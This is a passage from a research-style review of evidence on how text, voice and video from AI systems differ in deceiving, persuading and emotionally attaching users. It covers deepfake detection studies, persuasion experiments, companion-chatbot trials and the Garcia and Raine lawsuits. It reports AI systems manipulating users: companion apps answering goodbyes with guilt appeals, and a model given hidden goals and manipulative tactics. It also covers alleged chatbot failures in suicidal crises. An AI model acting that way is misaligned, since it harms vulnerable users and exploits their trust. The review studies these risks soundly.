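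But the gap doesn't justify extending the image laws to text unchanged. A narrower offence could cover people who distribute explicit writing about a named private individual in order to distress them, with exceptions for journalism and serious literature. It would punish the humiliation without requiring consent for every written account of someone's life. Companies can act sooner than legislatures because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private businesses. A developer that permits erotic text can still stop its model from writing it about real people.

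## Experiments on deception and persuasion by text, audio and video

Most laws on fake likenesses cover pictures and sound but not writing, which fits the common belief that a convincing recording can fool or persuade people whom a written claim would not. Researchers have tested that belief by showing people the same material in different forms, and the answer depends on what they measure. Someone who sees a fake video of a politician taking a bribe may fail to notice that it is fake, believe that the bribery happened, or think less of the politician. Each of these effects can occur without the others. A viewer may think less of the politician even after recognising the fake, and believing the video may not stop someone from voting for him.

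### The same message as video and as text

The closest comparison of video with text predates current AI models. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) used 72 genuine clips: 48 professional political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. The researchers tested a selection of these on 7,609 Americans. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or see nothing. For one clip, in which Senator Bernie Sanders called for free public college, they asked whether people believed he had really said this and, separately, whether they agreed with it.

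People who watched a clip were more convinced than readers that the event had happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. They also agreed with the message more than readers did, but by only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen viewer would be more convinced than a randomly chosen reader about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For agreement, the figure is about 52 per cent for the advertisements and 53 per cent for the COVID-19 clips.

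The word "minimal" in the title is a little misleading, though. Reading the transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, roughly half of the video's total effect. Replacing every video in such a campaign with a transcript would therefore remove about half the effect, although the whole effect was small. Wittenberg and colleagues think their design probably exaggerates video's advantage, because people who want to persuade readers write articles rather than transcripts of advertisements.

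Those clips were all real, but in autumn 2020 Barari, Lucas and Munger tested fakes that a professional actor and industry partners helped them make (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*). They invented a scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren and showed it to participants in a mock Facebook feed as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a text story. Other participants saw an acted skit, an ordinary attack advertisement or no fake news. The sample of 5,724 respondents was nationally representative. The video deceived 42 per cent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the audio or text did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

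Video may have increased belief in one experiment and not in the other because the deepfakes of 2020 had visible flaws, which cancelled the advantage that real footage has. If so, fake video should become more believable than fake text as the flaws disappear. The content of a fake also mattered. When the same respondents later tried to pick out deepfakes from a feed of news clips, 89 per cent recognised a fake in which Donald Trump resigned the presidency, but only 21 per cent recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about tax.

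### Telling real from fake

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that people found fakes easier to spot when they could see and hear them. The researchers presented 32 short speeches attributed to Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them invented, as transcripts, silent video, audio or video with sound. In one experiment, 501 participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each guess. They were right 57 per cent of the time with transcripts, 64 per cent with silent video, 81 per cent with audio and 86 per cent with video and sound. They seem to have relied more on how a politician spoke than on what he said.

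This does not mean that fake quotations deceive people more than fake videos do. Nothing in a plausible quotation shows whether a politician said it, so readers have to guess, and they may not put much trust in their guesses. The participants also knew they were looking for fakes. In a later experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item. Only 32 per cent of responses to deepfake videos mentioned a suspicion that something was fabricated, and the share was lower still for fake audio (13 per cent) and fake transcripts (7 per cent).

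Better tools remove some of the clues. Among 302 other participants, 83 per cent of judgements were correct when a voice actor supplied the sound for a deepfake, but only 72 per cent when a text-to-speech program did.

More recent studies have used stronger video generators. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half real and half AI-generated. Participants were right 60 per cent of the time. They recognised 79 per cent of the clips a model had animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged whether videos of crisis events were real or generated, and mistook 34 per cent of the generated ones for real.

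Accuracy on fakes alone can mislead, because a viewer who calls every video fake scores 100%. The table therefore also shows how often people called genuine videos fake. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of skill.

| Videos | Fakes called fake (%) | Real videos called fake (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speeches, actor's voice (published 2024) | 83 | 14 | 69 |
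| Political speeches, synthetic voice (published 2024) | 72 | 14 | 58 |
| Silent clips by Veo 3 (2025) | 43 | 36 | 7 |
| Crisis events, several generators (2026) | 60.3 | 22.8 | 37.5 |

Viewers could barely tell Veo 3 videos from real ones. But that result rests on six clips, which the researchers had picked as the best of several attempts, and the lack of sound made the task harder. Groh's participants were also right only 64 per cent of the time with silent video, close to the 60 per cent in the newer study. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people who judged real and partly altered videos were right 75 per cent of the time. The evidence that people are getting worse at spotting fake video is therefore suggestive at best. The newer studies also didn't test transcripts or audio-only versions of the same clips, so they cannot show directly whether the gap between modalities has closed. Still, the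 best generators seem to be removing the visual clues that made fake video easier to detect than fake text.

Viewers have also become suspicious of real footage. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* judged genuine nature scenes to be fake about half the time, which is the kind of distrust Rini feared.

### Cloned voices

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to clone the voices of more than 200 people. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in about 80 per cent of trials, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports. They correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

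Tang (2026), in *VIPBench*, found that listeners were harder to fool. In that experiment, 1,290 people made 124,876 judgements about pairs of recordings of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, 41 per cent of responses said that they were different people. Listeners still accepted the clones 59 per cent of the time, and a fraudster who telephones hundreds of people needs to fool only some of them.

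Knowing the speaker may not protect listeners much against voice clones. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier work, in much of which people's accuracy was between 60 and 80 per cent. In one of those studies, people who knew a university professor's voice identified a clone of it correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Training helped in some experiments, but a background in computing did not.

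A ban on audio output probably does the most good here. A text model can impersonate a relative in writing well enough for phishing, but it cannot produce the voice that a parent would recognise on the phone. The size of the benefit is unknown, because participants in these experiments only judged recordings in a quiet test. The experiments did not measure whether more people would send money after a call in a cloned voice than after a written message making the same request.

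### Damage from fakes that people doubt

The Warren experiment suggested that a fake video harms a politician no more than a fake story does. But in an experiment with 2,085 people, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation, whereas text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

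It is hard to say which result is the better guide. Dan tested several messages, so the finding is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one clip. Barari and colleagues had a larger sample but used a single scandal about a presidential candidate, and many respondents probably already had firm opinions of her. A fake might do more harm to someone the audience knows nothing else about, such as a local official or a new colleague. The quality of the fake may also matter. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes experiments with amateur fakes that may have worked no better than plain-text misinformation, although each participant saw only one or two of the fakes.

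Spotting a fake does not necessarily prevent the damage. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 people the same false message from the same politician as a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video in a false context. Participants found the deepfake hard to believe, but it still misled them about the facts and lowered their opinion of the politician. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, reports a similar result from the communication researcher Michael Hameleers, whose deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. These results support Sobel's view that a depiction can injure someone without being taken for a record. However, *Beyond Credibility* tested only videos, so it does not show whether a written lie that readers found hard to believe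 would have done the same.

Fakes also help people deny things that are true. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found that politicians can regain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. These denials were less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report, which gives some support to Rini's claim that recordings keep people honest. But an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suggests that this support is weakening, because false claims of fakery did discredit genuine audiovisual material.

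### Chatbots with a voice or a face

Unlike an advertisement or a deepfake, a chatbot can answer objections, but few experiments have tested whether it persuades people better when it speaks or has a face. The most informative so far, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of four talking avatars, a text chatbot or no conversation. One avatar was an ordinary unnamed woman. The text chatbot had a similar personality, the same facts about packaging and parallel instructions, so the two differed in little besides modality.

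After a conversation of at least five minutes, participants chose between products in a simulated shop. Those who had spoken to the ordinary avatar picked 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than those who had typed to the chatbot. The chatbot did no better than no conversation. On a seven-point scale of environmental attitudes, the avatar's advantage over the chatbot was 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29), so it may have been zero. No version changed how much people were willing to donate.

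A text-only rule would therefore have removed the whole measured effect in the shopping task. This is the best evidence against the view that modality hardly matters to persuasion. However, participants made no real purchases, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the voice, the face, and speaking instead of typing.

Outside politics and shopping, *Future You* (2025) tested an AI that plays the user's older self. Its text version raised participants' hope by 0.33 points, and its voice and avatar versions by 0.37 each. The paper reports no advantage for any modality. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI persuaded people in writing and in speech, but only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could read a transcript as they listened.

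A larger spoken experiment had no text group. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British participants talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The full sample of 616 people included a group that only recorded their own views. The model moved opinions towards whichever side the researchers had assigned it, although they had told it only to hold a position and not to persuade. Spoken conversation with a model can clearly change political opinions, but Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse.

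### How far text alone can persuade

Researchers know much more about written conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with a model that argued for one side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, further than a fixed message from the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. These figures imply that a conversation shifted opinion by about 10 points and a message by about 7. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

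So text becomes considerably more persuasive when it is interactive, and a text-only rule doesn't prevent this. Text chatbots have also outperformed the kind of videos that campaigns use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In one of them, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, while others discussed the subject with a chatbot. Compared with an unrelated video, the advocate raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. The chatbots had far more time and typically wrote more than 600 words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text versus video. But a company that allows only text can't assume that its product is less persuasive than a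 political advertisement.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who wrote under the same conditions. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions on British policy 8.2 points further than members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters against the same AI reduced its lead to 4.1 points. In a separate test of real donations to Save the Children, the AI raised 14.7 pence more from each £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

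The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, although it still moved opinions by about 10 points. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

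This matters for modality because speech is slow. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and a listener can't skim. A voice assistant that used the same strategy would have to say less or talk for longer, so text may well be more persuasive than speech when persuasion depends on the quantity of argument. Tone of voice might make up the difference, but testing this would require a trial in which the same model argues the same case in writing and aloud.

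Most of the effect fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage on average. But 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote, and the effect doesn't need to last if the persuader talks to people shortly before they decide.

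Attitudes are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and found that those that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. In its second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition. The avatar experiment showed a similar difference between effects on choices and effects on attitudes. Small effects of video on attitudes therefore do not prove that video has small effects on behaviour.

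Text alone can also manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in text-only chats, in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, and in one condition also told it to use manipulative tactics. Other participants read fixed information cards that favoured one option. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about money. Results differed between topics and countries, and using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful. A rule against text that looks manipulative could therefore miss some text that changes people's beliefs or behaviour.

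### What a text-only rule would change

These findings give a developer a stronger reason to withhold cloned voices than to withhold video from political argument. A cloned voice supplies something that text lacks, and many listeners accept it as real. Presenting a political message as video rather than text modestly increases belief that the event took place, but has much less effect on whether people agree with the message. The case for withholding video of fake scandals falls somewhere between, because Dan's experiment suggests that video does damage that text does not, while the Warren experiment suggests that the two are about equally damaging.

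A text-only rule also does not cap persuasion, because models are writing increasingly persuasive text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders, with an effect size of 0.02 standard deviations. Within months, Hackenburg and colleagues showed newer models outperforming human champions at persuasion.

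Almost all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid for their attention. The conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a political chatbot for that long without being paid. Most participants also saw or heard each fake or argument only once. Repetition might strengthen the effects, or people might learn to ignore the source. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person who does.

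Video may have a larger advantage over text in ordinary use than in these experiments. Survey participants have to look at whatever they are given, whether it is a transcript or a clip. On a phone, a clip may start by itself, while a reader may scroll past a paragraph. If video works mainly by getting noticed, experiments that guarantee attention will underestimate what a ban on video output would achieve. A field trial that released the same message in both forms and counted how many people stopped to look at each would help to settle this.

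## Trials and case reports on emotional dependence on text and voice chatbots

A chatbot can harm its user through conversation alone, for example by taking the place of friends or by replying badly to someone in a crisis. A ban on images would do little to prevent either. Withholding voice might do more, because a lonely person could become more attached to a warm voice that answers at once than to words on a screen. However, the largest trial to give some people text and others voice found no significant difference.

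### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The MIT Media Lab, a university research centre, ran the trial with OpenAI over 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report results for 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three modes:

1. Text only.
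2. A neutral voice, which OpenAI had instructed to be professional and emotionally distant.
3. An engaging voice, with a livelier personality than ChatGPT's default.

They also randomly assigned the subject of conversation. Some participants received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for finishing, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

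Neither the mode nor the subject had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Time spent using the chatbot predicted them much better. Participants who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. According to Phang and colleagues, the heaviest users socialised less by the end and became more dependent.

In an earlier analysis of the same data, which Phang and colleagues summarise, people with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people with text who spent equal time with the chatbot. With longer use, however, people with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people with text. The revised paper of October 2025 reports no significant effect of mode, and it is the better guide. Holding time constant can hide harm if a voice leads people to talk for longer. That may have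 happened here, since the most common group among the top tenth of users by time was the one with the engaging voice and a free choice of subject.

The link between time spent with the chatbot and harm is only a correlation. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so those who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the trial than at the start, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway.

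Several features of the trial could have hidden a real difference between voice and text. People in the voice groups could also type, which made the groups more alike. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they could not detect any change during it. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 39 per cent finished, so the results could miss people who left because the experience upset them.

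With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large average effect of voice over a month, but it can't exclude a small one.

### Why voice users looked more attached on ChatGPT itself

Outside the trial, voice conversations on ChatGPT did look more emotional than text ones. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 398,707 conversations from late 2024 for emotional cues such as loneliness, affection and pet names. Most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones.

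That gap probably reflects who chooses voice, and for what, more than what voice does to people. In the trial, which assigned modes at random, the classifiers flagged the chatbot's own messages more often in text than with either voice. On the platform, they flagged slightly more conversations in the older voice mode, which turned speech into text and read the reply aloud, than in the newer one, which handled speech directly. If a more lifelike voice caused the gap, the newer mode should have been flagged more often, although Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have been used to it.

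If people who want emotional conversation merely prefer to speak, removing voice would probably lead many of them to type instead, and their attachment would move to text.

A small minority accounts for much of the emotional use. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of the newer voice mode. Most rarely or never triggered a given classifier for emotional cues, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. Harm to such a small minority can easily go undetected in an average over 981 people.

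### How much attachment text can produce

Trials of text chatbots show that a chatbot's manner can change how attached users become to it, even when the modality stays the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and disclosed more about themselves as the weeks passed. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each chatted with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional subjects or public policy.

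The relationship-seeking versions made people 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. The table gives the effects on three other signs of attachment.

| Sign of attachment | Relationship-seeking instead of avoiding (points) | Emotional subjects instead of policy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

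These figures compare warm models with deliberately cold ones, so the difference from an ordinary chatbot would be smaller. Some of the extra reliance is also unsurprising, since people have more use for advice about their own problems than about government policy. Still, attachment persisted even as the pleasure faded. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their sadness at parting increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

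Attachment was highest with moderately, rather than strongly, relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already leaned in that direction. A developer could change this by training its model to write differently, but removing the voice would leave the same warmth in the text.

Even one short written conversation can change whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss a recent emotional experience by text for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Preferring a chatbot to a stranger is very different from giving up one's friends. However, Shi and colleagues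 also used data from the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial, in which people's preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

Other trials are more reassuring about average users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the 183 participants chatted with a companion or played word games daily for 21 days, and that the word games were more habit-forming. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which students texted either a chatbot or another student. Those who texted the chatbot were less likely to keep up the routine afterwards, and only those who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks.

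Commercial products may be more habit-forming than the chatbots in these trials, because companies have a reason to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises an audit of six major companion apps. Five answered users' goodbyes with manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, and these increased engagement. Such replies work in writing, so a text-only rule would allow them.

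### Voices, avatars and robots since the trial

By late 2026, there was little new evidence comparing emotional dependence on voice and text chatbots. The avatar experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn measured shopping choices after one conversation, so it could not show whether people grew attached. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) describes software for adding an animated figure to a commercial voice assistant. It cites the null result of the MIT and OpenAI trial and treats the effect of a visible body as a question that still needs testing.

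There is too little evidence on robots to fill the gap. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants in total and found no significant effect on loneliness. The estimate was compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a large harm.

*Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* reports from interviews with users of companion chatbots that a chatbot's voice can help to evoke feelings, in addition to what it says. These users had long relationships with their companions, some of them romantic, so a voice might matter more to them than to most people whom researchers pay to talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. That possibility is a reason to run more trials comparing voice with text, because users can't easily tell how attached they would have become through text alone.

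### *Garcia* and *Raine*

The most serious allegations concern written conversations. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old boy. His mother alleged in October 2024 that Character.AI's design had drawn him into an intense attachment. According to her complaint, its characters engaged him in sexual and romantic conversation, one presented itself as a therapist, and the product did not get him help when he wrote about suicide.

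The court never decided whether these allegations were true. The judge let most of the claims proceed, but at that stage she had to assume the facts in the complaint were true, and the parties settled in January 2026 before trial. It is established that the boy used the chatbot for a long time and that he died, but not that the chatbot caused his death.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, which had already barred minors from open-ended chat, went bankrupt in October 2026. Nguyen (2026), writing for Oregon's justice department in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, reports that a bipartisan coalition of states filed a notice with the bankruptcy court about the company's safety and privacy practices. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company,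 so it could delay any remaining claims by families.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. They allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that he sent it photographs showing that he was in danger, and that it continued the conversation in writing. If so, restricting its output to text would not have protected him, because it was already replying in text.

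OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its November 2025 response, it argued that the boy had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. On the day the suit became public, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission supports the Raines' account of how the product could fail, but does not show what caused this death. No verdict in the case appears to be public.

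Many more plaintiffs have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, most of them filed within a few days in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in July, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. These allegations are untested. Because ChatGPT can also speak, such a case can count as harm from text alone only if the records show that the person used only text.

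### Why neither kind of evidence settles the risk

Trials can isolate the effect of modality because they assign it at random, but they are far too small to detect rare, severe outcomes. Even if none of the 981 participants had suffered a severe outcome, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the monthly rate would still extend to about 1 in 330. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2025 at more than 400 million. At a rate of 1 in 330, that many people would have about 1.2 million severe outcomes a month.

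Comparing text and voice is even harder. If text led to a severe outcome for one user in 10,000 and voice doubled that rate, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Trials also exclude or protect vulnerable people, for good ethical reasons. Kirk and colleagues, for example, monitored their participants' welfare throughout.

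Lawsuits bring severe outcomes to light, but nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm, or how many a chatbot helped. Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 36,000 deaths a year among 400 million users. People already in distress may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would raise that number without chatbots being the cause.

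The transcripts are still better evidence than this arithmetic might suggest. They can show whether a chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help, and a company can correct that failure before anyone proves that it caused a death. They can also show whether the dangerous exchange was in writing, but not whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly treats dependency-like use, a milder harm, as documented in some groups but not yet measured as an effect on the whole population.

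### Whether voice adds risk beyond text

The best available evidence suggests that voice adds little or nothing to average dependence over a month of light use by adults. This evidence comes mainly from one trial of a voice system from 2024, and nearly 70 per cent of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. We can infer little from it about children, people in romantic relationships with a companion chatbot, or the few who talk for hours a day. The evidence on how animated figures and robots affect dependence is too weak to support even a provisional conclusion.

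Some caution about voice may be reasonable for those groups, especially if further trials show that it leads people to talk for longer. But a text-only rule would still let chatbots act warmly, discuss personal subjects and hold long conversations, all of which these studies associate with attachment. Nor would it prevent the failures in a crisis that the Garcia and Raine families allege. OpenAI's advisers warned that erotic chat could encourage unhealthy dependence, even though the company planned to offer it only as text. The crisis procedures and break reminders in California's companion-chatbot law, which is already in force, are aimed more directly at these problems.

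Removing a chatbot's voice can also hurt users who have grown attached to it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on Replika, a companion app whose users reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended their relationships with the chatbot. A company that wants to avoid dependence on a voice would therefore do better to decide whether to offer one before releasing it.

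## What surveys, hotline records and offender studies show

Researchers can't ethically make sexual fakes of their participants or give abuse imagery to people at risk of offending, so the evidence on these harms comes from expert opinion, victims' accounts, hotline records and studies of offenders. Most of this evidence supports treating realistic images as especially dangerous to the people they show. It doesn't show that writing is safe, largely because hardly anyone has counted or studied it.

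### How experts rank the modalities

In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 54 specialists to rate from 1 to 7 how threatening each modality is for spreading disinformation. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a shorter paper by the same team, reports 21 experts' answers to the same question. The table gives the average ratings.

| Modality | 54 experts, in general | 54 experts, on health | 21 experts, in general |
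|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 6.19 | 5.13 | 6.4 |
| Audio | 5.91 | 5.02 | 5.9 |
| Images | 5.74 | 5.13 | 5.8 |
| Text | 5.57 | 5.80 | 6.1 |

In the larger survey, respondents rated video the most serious threat and text the least, but the averages were only 0.62 points apart, about a tenth of the scale. Because individual answers varied, the true gap among experts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 points. The 0.28-point gap between video and audio could easily be due to chance. All four averages are well above the midpoint of 4, so the typical respondent saw even AI-written text as a serious threat.

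The order also changed with the subject. Video ranked first for politics, at 6.31, and voice cloning ranked first for finance, at 5.65. Text ranked first for health, perhaps because false medical claims mostly reach people in writing. Loth and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap in health and finance, so these rankings are only suggestive. Still, they do not support one text-only rule for every subject.

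The 21 experts in the shorter paper ranked text second, and several of them feared its cumulative effect. A fake video misrepresents one event, and journalists can debunk it, but thousands of invented comments, reviews and posts can misrepresent what the public thinks, an effect Loth and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". An experiment that shows each participant a single fake article would miss this effect, because each comment does little harm on its own.

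The two papers probably aren't independent evidence, because the team collected the answers over overlapping periods and described the 21 respondents as a first wave. If the 54 respondents include all 21, the other 33 rated text at about 5.2 on average, nearly a point lower than the first group did, while the two groups rated audio almost identically. The position of text therefore seems to depend heavily on who replies, and only 11.9 per cent of the people the researchers contacted replied.

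Experiments give less support to ranking video first. Loth and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people find fake video and audio harder to recognise than fake text, but Groh's participants did much better with video and audio than with transcripts. The invented Warren scandal deceived as many people in writing as on video. The experts could still be right, because they can take into account how widely a video spreads, which those experiments didn't measure. But they could also be repeating a common assumption, and we can't tell which from their ratings.

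When Loth and colleagues asked respondents to choose up to three urgent risks, 78 per cent chose election interference by deepfake video. No other option mentioned elections, so this one probably attracted people who were worried about elections in general, which makes the result less decisive than it looks.

These experts rated regulation, watermarking, media literacy, enforcement by platforms and technical detection, but nobody asked them whether restricting output modality would help. Their modality ratings cover only disinformation, and an expert who rated text least threatening for that purpose might still consider it the most threatening way to teach someone to build a weapon.

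### People shown in sexual fakes

Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been targeted with sexual deepfakes and 10 who had made or shared them, or threatened to. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame, and damage to their work and family relationships, much as victims of authentic intimate images do. But deepfake victims also worried about who believed the images, and had to persuade people that they were fake.

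These accounts bear on the dispute over whether a fake has to deceive anyone to do harm. People can feel ashamed of a fake picture of themselves even if nobody believes it, which supports Sobel's view. They have to disprove it only if others believe it, or if they fear others will, so a reliable label might relieve that burden. A forged written message can impose the same burden, but an obviously fictional story doesn't.

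Threats caused lasting anxiety too. One woman attributed hers to the constant possibility that someone would share such an image. A written threat frightens people because the sender could easily carry it out. Restricting image generators might therefore make some written threats less credible, a benefit that comparing one picture with one paragraph would not capture.

Ten interviews with perpetrators suggested that easy tools and a feeling of anonymity had lowered the barriers to abuse. If so, some people would not make fakes if doing so took more effort, and a company could prevent some abuse by removing the feature that makes them from a popular product. However, so few interviews can't show how many people would give up rather than find another tool.

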